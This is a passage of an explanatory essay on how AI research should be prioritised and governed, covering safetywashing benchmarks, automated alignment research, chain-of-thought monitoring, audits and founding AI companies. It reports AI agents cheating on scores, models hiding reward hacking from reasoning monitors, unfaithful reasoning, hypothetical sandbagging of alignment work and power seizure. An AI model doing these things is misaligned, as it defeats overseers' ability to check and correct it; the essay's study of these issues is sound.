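Nielsen makes a broader version of the criticism in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that nobody would build nuclear bombs that went off at random. Similarly, he argues, work that makes AI systems do as they are told makes them more attractive to customers, investors and governments, which speeds up the development of more powerful systems. He thinks Christiano only partly confronted this problem.

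The events of 2026 give his argument some support. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after its agents got out of control, so better methods of control would probably have let it continue, but with safer models. That is a good trade if the methods still work on much more capable systems, because each product release then also funds part of the safety research that people will need later. If the methods stop working at some level of capability, they will have helped companies reach that level sooner and with too much confidence.

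The criticism also applies to some kinds of safety work more than others. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, while a test that detects whether a model is hiding its aims mostly gives its developer a reason to wait. A reliable test could also reassure buyers, however. A researcher who accepts Nielsen's argument still has a reason to work on such tests, particularly if companies have little reason to fund them.

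Control doesn't remove the danger of misuse, either. Nielsen argues that the basic issue is how much power an AI gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. On this view, methods of control need to come with defences and limits on who can use the systems. Otherwise, the safety side of the worked example is larger than 20 units.

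### What safety scores measure

Researchers have to measure safety and capability separately to find out whether safety is gaining on capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested how well common safety tests separate the two. The researchers took many language models' scores on standard capability tests and combined them into a single number for each model, the one that best accounted for the differences between models. Then they calculated how strongly scores on each safety test correlated with that number.

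Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including scores on a well-known test of truthfulness and on tests of moral knowledge. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But more capable models also knew more that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

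People need truthful models whatever makes them truthful, so a close correlation with capability doesn't show that truthfulness is unimportant. The correlation may show that capability research produces some safety, but it doesn't measure how much safety work advances capability. In the worked example, if each unit of capability work also yielded a tenth of a unit of safety, even the original ten and two would deliver safety only eight months late instead of four years. Researchers could then leave the parts of safety that improve with capability to the companies and work on the parts that don't.

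Honesty may be one such part. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and another group of colleagues found out what a model believes and then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. Safety and capability also moved separately in the experiments by Tice and colleagues with text about well-behaved AI, where harmful choices fell sharply while scores on capability tests fell slightly. Such work does not spill over into capabilities in the ordinary sense, but it could still attract customers by making a model easier to trust, and capability tests would not detect that effect.

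### The staged release of GPT-2

Researchers can also change the order of events by delaying publication. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible misuse, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time.

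Critics said that the announcement advertised the danger more than it reduced it, and that withholding the model kept outside researchers from studying it. OpenAI's defenders could reply that a fairly harmless model let the company practise for a dangerous one at little risk. The delay let people prepare a safeguard first, as Bostrom's principle recommends. But OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, so we can't tell from this case whether nine months of preparation would have been enough for a dangerous model.

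It does show that such a delay can be short. By August two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 of computing. Copying a leading model now costs far more, so withholding one should work better for a while. The safeguard didn't last long either. Later models wrote more like people, and in 2023 OpenAI withdrew a newer detector because it was too inaccurate.

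## How should AI research be conducted when AI systems do much of it?

By late 2026, a laboratory deciding what to develop first had to allocate machines' work as well as people's. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude led a task when it completed most of the work from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved it.

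A laboratory whose AI systems do much of its research decides how much AI labour goes to alignment, whether people can read the systems' reasoning, and what checks a result must pass before it influences a successor model. It also decides what to measure and publish about the process, and who chooses the next model's aims.

### How much AI labour should go to alignment?

A company can move AI agents from capability research to alignment research almost at once, which it can't do with people. This could affect the direction of an intelligence explosion by changing whether a dangerous system or the methods for making it safe arrive first. The switch uses computing power that could have gone into a more capable model, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well AI systems do alignment research.

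*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could mitigate ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and giving in to tricks that make a model answer harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could read each other's results.

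On each test, a method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model's result from 60 to 70 percent closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With two tests, a method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one and 10 percent on the other would score 20 percent overall, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

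The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on tests the agents had not seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150.

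The agents mostly did what the published literature suggested. On flattery, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an idea adapted from earlier work. In a single trial on the same failure, removing the literature survey cut the score from 29 to 21 percent. If this is typical, a paper published now could influence thousands of later AI experiments, which is the kind of leverage Vinge hoped for. But on two other failures the agents switched methods when they found one that scored better, so a paper's influence may last only until another method beats its own.

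### Why alignment research may be harder to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) why success on known failures might not carry over to the rest of the field. Capability researchers can often test an idea by checking whether it raises a number, such as a test score. Some alignment research can be tested this way too, but part of it is conceptual, such as working out whether a method that makes today's models honest would still work on models that people can no longer check. No quick experiment settles that question, and experts disagree about what a good answer would look like.

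Carlsmith also considered AI systems that do research but have aims of their own. Such a system might do capability research well but deliberately put less effort into alignment research, and people would be least likely to notice this where the work is hardest to judge. Even honest and able systems might not have enough time before more dangerous ones arrived. He was still fairly hopeful, partly because AI could first automate the alignment research that experiments can test, and people could use the results to get better at judging the rest.

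Suppose AI makes the easily checked parts of research ten times as fast and leaves the rest at human speed. If those parts make up 90 percent of capability research but only half of alignment research, capability research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. Adding more agents could never make alignment research more than twice as fast. A company would do better to move people to the half that AI can't speed up, or to find ways to make that half easier to check.

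Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment will then take much longer.

A company that misjudged the balance between safety and capability research might see its scores on tests for known failures improve while new kinds of misbehaviour kept appearing in real use. To catch this earlier, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing how quickly AI improves at safety research tasks and at capability research tasks. It also suggests asking safety teams and other teams how much AI helps them.

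### Keeping reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Developers decide whether to preserve this readable reasoning and whether to train on what it contains. The reasoning can reveal that a model is pursuing the wrong aim before that model helps to build another one. In the study of automated researchers, an AI monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

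Penalising a model's bad reasoning during training can hide misbehaviour without stopping it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning had caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but no longer mentioned it. In his November lectures, Christiano said that penalising cheating itself sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. He thinks developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes.

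Readable reasoning is also incomplete. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. So incriminating reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

How much a company must give up to keep its models' reasoning readable depends on how models develop. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in late 2025 that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. It would get similar ability and better monitoring, but would need more computing power to run the model. The company would give up more if someone found a much more efficient way for models to reason without words. Vinge's argument about competition would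 then apply, because a company that kept to ordinary language would fall behind.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its new leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Reduced monitorability matters more when a company's models help with its research, because people have less information for checking that work.

If readable reasoning stopped working as a safeguard, monitors would find fewer suspicious thoughts while other tests found as much misbehaviour as before. A company that looked only at the monitors' results would think it had made progress. Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers to do better on tests of monitorability. That might help, but it would also put training pressure on the reasoning, so the company would need other tests that it never used in training.

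### Checking results before they shape a successor

A laboratory also has to decide when to believe what its AI researchers report. A false result about a new training method can do more damage than an ordinary bug if the laboratory uses the method on its next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the laboratory may never detect the resulting flaw, and that removing it may require retraining the model.

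In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of such results on questions with no score to improve. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's main question to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

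The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and they found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that AI review could help check AI research, but only if someone can stop a result from going forward until its problems are fixed.

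Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models might do better.

The agents in this study and in Chen and colleagues' study ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The model did very well when it had a score to raise and badly when it had to judge for itself whether it had answered the question. This fits Carlsmith's argument, but the weakness doesn't seem confined to alignment. If open-ended capability research is also hard to automate, AI may speed up capability progress less than one would expect from its test scores, and alignment may not fall as far behind.

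Human review is getting thinner in at least some places. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that people were producing more code but writing fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts that ran fleets of automated agents. Comments per line are a rough measure, since reviewers may read code without commenting on it. Companies may also review their own code differently. But OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said that researchers there are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models.

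Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. Until they can, they must stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it. Repeated failures would lead to stricter consequences, including withdrawing releases.

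Auditors could examine a random sample of research projects instead of all of them. If nobody understands 5 percent of a company's projects, an auditor who picks 20 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of these, and one who picks 60 has a 95 percent chance. The audits would therefore be good at revealing a widespread problem, but could easily miss a single dangerous project unless the auditor already had a reason to choose it.

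A more serious limitation of the proposal is that Bodkin and colleagues would not expect people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. An audit could therefore show that researchers know what they changed in training, but not that they know how the change affected the model's values.

Another possible check is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026 OpenAI discussed making safety cases before training runs. The successor model doesn't exist at that stage, so the argument has to rely on the training data, the methods, and the tests researchers will run during training. This is less informative than testing a finished model, but the company can still change the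 plan easily, and it won't have a dangerous model to guard if the argument fails.

All these checks take time, and Anthropic expects human review to limit the speed of AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company could test its checks by tracing serious defects back to the review that should have caught them. If more defects were found only after a model had been trained on the faulty work, the checks would be failing.

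### Measuring the loop

Companies also have to decide which parts of this process to measure and who to tell about the results. Measurement can't improve a successor's values by itself, but it could help people notice that they are losing control while they still have time to respond. Genewein and colleagues call tracking AI research automation a relatively modest step that might help people forecast AI progress and perhaps steer it.

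Chan and colleagues are especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow the gap by leaving detailed records of its work and giving people more time to check it. It can also widen the gap by producing more than people can read, or by leaving them with too little practical experience to recognise mistakes. They propose 14 measures, including these:

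| Measure | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check AI's work |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | How much gets past reviewers |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the systems need closer supervision |
| Share of computing power used for each kind of research | Whether AI is doing more of the work |
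| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over |

Generation time, which limits how sharply self-improvement can accelerate, is hard to measure from training dates alone. According to The Indian Express, METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, the first in July, the second in August to September, and the third in September to October. They finished only a month or two apart, but the training runs may have overlapped, and the first model may have contributed little to the second. To measure generation time, a company would have to record when each model began doing useful research and which later models used the results.

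Measurements can also fail to change what anyone does. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of its published automation measures would trigger limits. Anthropic has warning thresholds for AI-driven acceleration, but it isn't always clear whether the company has crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

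Publishing more of the evidence could help rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's November assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's methods but could hide one reckless company among several careful ones. To find that company, a government would need separate figures and some way to verify them.

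### Who decides what a successor should be?

The last decision is how much say people should keep in choosing a successor's aims. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, addressed this in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own.

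Weak recursion is very common. Metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. As far as Ball knows, strong recursion has never happened. He thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them.

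Ball thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it. But he warns against treating all use of AI in AI research as dangerous. Every leading company's safety plans rely on AI to monitor agents, improve security and do alignment research, so a ban on using AI to improve AI would make safety harder to achieve, and it could also hold back medicine. He favours placing outside evaluators inside the companies and requiring the companies to disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits.

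Ball's employer would benefit from the lighter rules, but the study of automated researchers supports part of his argument. A blanket ban would have prevented those agents from finding ways to make models less deceptive with few resources.

Ball's distinction is less helpful for judging whether a successor will have the right values. In most of the experiments on inherited traits, people ran the training, and the models still picked up preferences from earlier models. That is weak recursion by Ball's definition, and it can change a model's values without any system acting on its own. Ball accepts that weak recursion can also be very fast. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

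The boundary could also be hard to see from inside a company. People might approve every step of the research but understand a little less of it each month. No single approval would hand control to the AI systems, but the approvals might eventually become meaningless. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called for explicit human approval and assistance whenever an AI system improves itself. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people can't meaningfully approve work they don't understand.

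An early experiment by Chen and colleagues shows one way to divide the work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to reduce all ten failures at once. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it was trying to raise that score and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

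Sonnet 5 could choose the examples, but not the training method, which failures to correct, or the rules for rejecting a bad result. A company could extend this arrangement by letting AI systems search for methods while people write the standard for the successor, choose the tests, and keep the power to reject the successor. That would be slower than letting the systems revise the standard as they went. The company would also have to keep enough people who understood the research, even after AI had made most of their other work unnecessary.

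People might lose this authority without any visible accident. Reviewers would approve almost everything, and people would struggle to explain why the standard for the latest model differed from the standard for the previous one. A high approval rate could also mean the work was good, so a company should occasionally give its reviewers proposals with known mistakes and count how many they reject.

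## Do we know enough now to choose well, and who should choose?

Early research choices have the most time to take effect, but people must make them when they know least about the systems they want to influence. Vinge admitted that people may not know which nudge is right. A researcher who takes this seriously might decide to wait until the problem is clearer, or even leave it to later AI systems.

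### When work is worth most

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) asked how the value of such work depends on when people do it. Ord compared foresight to nearsightedness, because distant threats are harder to make out. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might later learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, or that regulation mattered more than technical work. Other AI researchers might have solved the same problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

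He also described four reasons to start early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner does more good. Skills and better organisation bring benefits for longer if people develop them early. Early work can also recruit people or raise money, so that others do more work later. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of the last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

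Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of work later. That would require growth of about 20 percent a year for 25 years, and in 2014 the experts surveyed typically expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. If only five years are left, the same growth turns one hour into two and a half. A shorter wait weakens the case for building capacity first. It also weakens the case for postponing direct research, because people can now see the problem more clearly.

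But nobody knows how long is left. Ord returned to the question in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His middle estimate for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He recommends giving extra weight to an early arrival, because people would be least prepared for it, but he doesn't want everyone to give up slow projects. For example, a book that takes five years to have any influence would keep about 80 percent of its expected value, because he gives such AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time.

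Ord's distinctions can help a research group choose how to keep future AI systems' reasoning readable. The group could build a monitor for one current model, but this direct work might be useless if the next model reasons differently. It could try to get developers to agree not to use designs whose reasoning nobody can read. That would set a course, and it should be easier now than after companies have built products around such designs. The group could train people to recognise when a model's written reasoning doesn't match what it does. It could also study how reasoning changes over several generations of models. This work has serial depth, because adding researchers doesn't let anyone examine a model that doesn't exist yet.

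By Ord's argument, the group should start with the agreement, the training and the long study, and leave most of the work on the monitor until later. It might still build a rough monitor early to find out whether readable reasoning is worth protecting. Ord went further in a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (recorded in July 2026), where he argued for an immediate ban on chains of thought that people can't monitor.

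The group could still choose the wrong direction. If models' written reasoning turned out to be a poor guide to what they are doing, an early agreement would have protected the wrong safeguard and given people false confidence. Ord's distinctions are more useful for deciding what to do first than for judging which direction is right.

### Leaving decisions to later AI

Another option is to leave most of these decisions to AI systems that will be much better than people at making them. Suppose ten researchers spend five years on a problem, for a total of 50 years of work. If a company later has AI systems that can do the work of 10,000 researchers, it can repeat that work in less than two days. Unless somebody needs the answer before then, the researchers have brought it forward by less than two days.

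In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how a sceptic could argue that alignment is the only thing to work on now. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong aims will take over and other preparations won't matter, while people can ask one with the right aims to solve their remaining problems.

This argument challenges the case for early work on weapons, political power and new institutions, but not for early choices about how to align AI systems, because the argument itself depends on someone getting alignment right. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of that work can wait. They see little value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

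MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. Their most convincing example is a small group that uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. That group would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI systems to seize power with the help of people who already had some. The example depends only on the order of events, so it doesn't require a precise forecast.

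Some preparation is also slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, political terms usually last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. Leaders also need time to learn a subject before they can make good decisions about it. This is a good reason to care about who is in charge just before an explosion, but a much weaker reason to focus on today's leaders if the explosion is ten years away. Ord points out that AI arriving in 2035 would come in the presidential term after next, when the leading companies might be different too.

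MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about precedents is weaker. They note that countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and they expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But for most of that time hardly anyone could make money from the Moon or asteroids, so its age is poor evidence that a rule would survive once breaking it brought an enormous advantage.

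They also think some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of being first to superintelligence and controlling all the world's resources. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of those resources, because the first resources it gets are worth more to it than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, so that all the resources are worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

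That is why such a deal would have to come early. But the winner would have the same reason to break the deal later as to refuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making these promises credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI might help. The deal also becomes less attractive to the leading country as its lead grows.

Their best answer to the idea of leaving decisions to AI is that developers will decide how AI advisers behave, including whether they flatter users, question users' assumptions or help politicians pursue their own interests at everyone else's expense. Even a very intelligent adviser could make a decision worse if it has bad habits. Early standards for advisers could therefore affect many later decisions, if successor models inherit them or developers keep applying them.

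People also have to be able to use good advice. In 2025, American and British officials who worked on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most capable models. Changing the rules for buying and securing these systems would take time and would be useful even if no intelligence explosion followed.

A later explosion could still go better than an early one. If companies don't fully automate AI research until 2045, safety researchers will have had about 20 more years to understand the problem, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They might also have a lot of human-level AI labour to use during the explosion. But they could have fewer good ways to spend their money if the field became crowded, or less influence if the leading work moved to China.

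### Effects that could go either way

Even well-timed safety work could make things worse by letting companies build more powerful AI before a serious failure. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this to a climber who is certain to fall at some point. Better equipment lets him climb higher first, so the fall does more damage.

We can judge whether safety work helps without being certain of its effects, but we need fairly good estimates of how it changes both the chance of failure and the damage a failure would do. Suppose it cuts the chance of failure from 90 to 60 percent but raises the damage from 10 units to 20. The expected damage rises from 9 to 12. If the damage rises only to 14, the expected damage falls to 8.4. This comparison leaves out what people learn from small failures, and the possibility that safety work prevents a fatal one altogether.

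Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This slightly delays both people and everyone they meet afterwards. Eventually, the delay may change the moment at which a couple conceives, so a different child is born. That child's actions could easily matter more than the help did, for better or worse.

These effects usually won't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will be about 80 units from zero on average, in either direction. A known benefit of one unit is tiny by comparison. But you have no more reason to expect a good total than a bad one, so the expected total is zero and you can still choose based on the known benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it is a serious problem.

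She uses the term complex cluelessness for cases where people have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out, and treating each side as 50 percent likely would be arbitrary.

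*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is still useful for judging research choices, even if its boundary is blurred. The unknown effects of choosing one office over another for an AI laboratory give no reason to prefer either, but the effects of founding the laboratory are much harder to set aside.

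### Founding an AI company to make AI safer

People worried about advanced AI helped found three of the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said the following year that AI was his number one risk for this century. In a May 2015 email that became public years later through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Anthropic reasons, much as Vinge did, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

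Critics say the founders sped up the race they were worried about. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, and Google released a competing chatbot within months. Anthropic then became another strong competitor. Even warnings about AI may have contributed. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to say this about a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.

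Defenders can reply that the technology was coming anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had an unreleased chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but held it back, and the rush began anyway. Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals. In 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year.

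Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise. Without OpenAI, Google might have developed language models slowly, or a less careful company might have started the rush a year later. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more cautious, or they might have had no influence. How we judge either company depends on which alternative we compare it with.

Whether founding a careful AI company reduces the risk of disaster can depend on small changes in how its rivals behave. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20 percent without the company. The company has a 25 percent chance of being the first to build a dangerously capable system, and if it is first, the chance of disaster is only 10 percent. If it has no effect on its rivals, founding it cuts the overall risk to 17.5 percent. But the extra competition may also make the rivals less careful. If their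 risk rises by 3 points, to 23 percent, the overall risk is 19.75 percent, and the company has helped slightly. If their risk rises by 4 points, the overall risk is 20.5 percent, and the company has done harm. Nobody could have predicted a one-point difference in 2015 or 2021, and nobody can measure it now.

The founders seem to have faced complex cluelessness, since there were specific reasons to expect a lot of good and a lot of harm, and these were too different to cancel out. The present race doesn't show that the founders should have known better, because some of the alternatives might have been worse. There is similar uncertainty about the development of training from human feedback.

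### Choosing without knowing the sign

Greaves suggests that a person in this position might reasonably hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. In the example, starting the company is better on some estimates and worse on others. One possible rule permits an action unless one alternative beats it on every estimate, so the founder may either start the company or not. A stricter rule forbids an action if any alternative beats it on even one estimate, so both choices are forbidden. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether starting the company is permissible. Greaves tentatively thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but the founder can't use any of the three to decide whether to start the company.

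She also points out that everyday decisions have the same structure. People choose careers and decide whether to have children despite strong, conflicting arguments, and most don't become paralysed. She thinks it may therefore be a mistake to be paralysed by the larger cases too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who chooses the wrong career mostly affects their own life.

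A practical response is to prefer reversible actions. Suppose a researcher has a new training method. Publishing it is worth 10 if it mainly helps safety and −20 if it mainly speeds up dangerous AI, and she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it mainly helps safety. Publishing now has an expected value of 1. If a year of private testing would settle the question, and the delay cut the benefit from 10 to 8, testing first would be worth 5.6. Testing first is better here because she could still withhold the method if it proved dangerous, which she can't do after publishing it. If she would learn nothing from the tests, the delay has no such advantage.

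It is easy to overestimate how reversible a decision will be. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive, giving it an apparent way to correct mistakes. By the time the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company had investors, a major partner in Microsoft and hundreds of employees with a financial interest in its success. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Anyone who wants a decision to stay reversible has to consider who will depend on it later.

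It also makes sense to favour work that helps in many scenarios. A better test for whether a model is lying would be useful whether an explosion came in three years, in thirty years or never. A plan for dividing the resources of the solar system would be useful in far fewer cases. Skilled people and money are also useful in many scenarios.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on cluelessness, doubts that building capacity avoids the problem. People may later use the capacity to deal with considerations nobody has thought of yet, but its unintended effects could still outweigh this benefit. The founders of the AI companies, for example, gathered talent and money for safety, and these also went into more capable AI. In *AMA*, a question session in July 2026, he said people's cluelessness was mostly due to the lack of a developed theory, so he doesn't seem to think it has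 to be permanent.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve if you know more, so it would be strange if nobody could justify even basic learning, or building skills in ways that have few side effects. This argument supports quiet research better than it supports starting a large company. But learning can have side effects too, for example when a study of how AI systems fail also shows how to make them more capable.

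Even if DiGiovanni is right, people would still have reasons to act. *Cluelessness*, an online summary of the argument, notes that it applies only to impartial attempts to do the most good for everyone, and that it doesn't imply that nothing matters. Researchers can still have duties not to deceive the public or expose people to obvious dangers. Those duties may rule out some reckless choices, but they don't settle which research would make an explosion go better.

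### By what right?

Even a researcher who chose well would be choosing for billions of people who had no say. When *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

The simplest case for public authority is that people who may be harmed should have some control over the risk. Unlike researchers, governments can also make rules that bind every company in a country, and can be voted out if they do badly. But one country's voters can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and a government might want AI mainly to gain power over its rivals or its own citizens.

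Developers have made small attempts to involve the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, which suggests that it matters who chooses them. But the exercise covered only one country, and it asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build more powerful systems.

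In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might work in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. He separated the question of who decides from that of who does the work. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations while only one scientist did the research.

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, objected to the idea that only a small, brilliant group could be trusted with the problem, which he called "Friendly AI vanguardism". He quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, who called Bostrom's plan "the highway to tyranny". Tsegaye argued that whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few, who might then use AI against the majority. Goertzel also doubted that governments could regulate AI, since regulating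 nuclear weapons already strains the political system, even though they need special materials and have few commercial uses.

Goertzel preferred open-source development, in which anyone can read, use and improve the code. Such a project could draw on the moral and technical ideas of people worldwide. He also thought it would probably lead to many advanced AI systems that had to cooperate, and guessed that this would be safer than having just one. He admitted that someone with bad aims could copy the code and use it to build killer robots or something worse.

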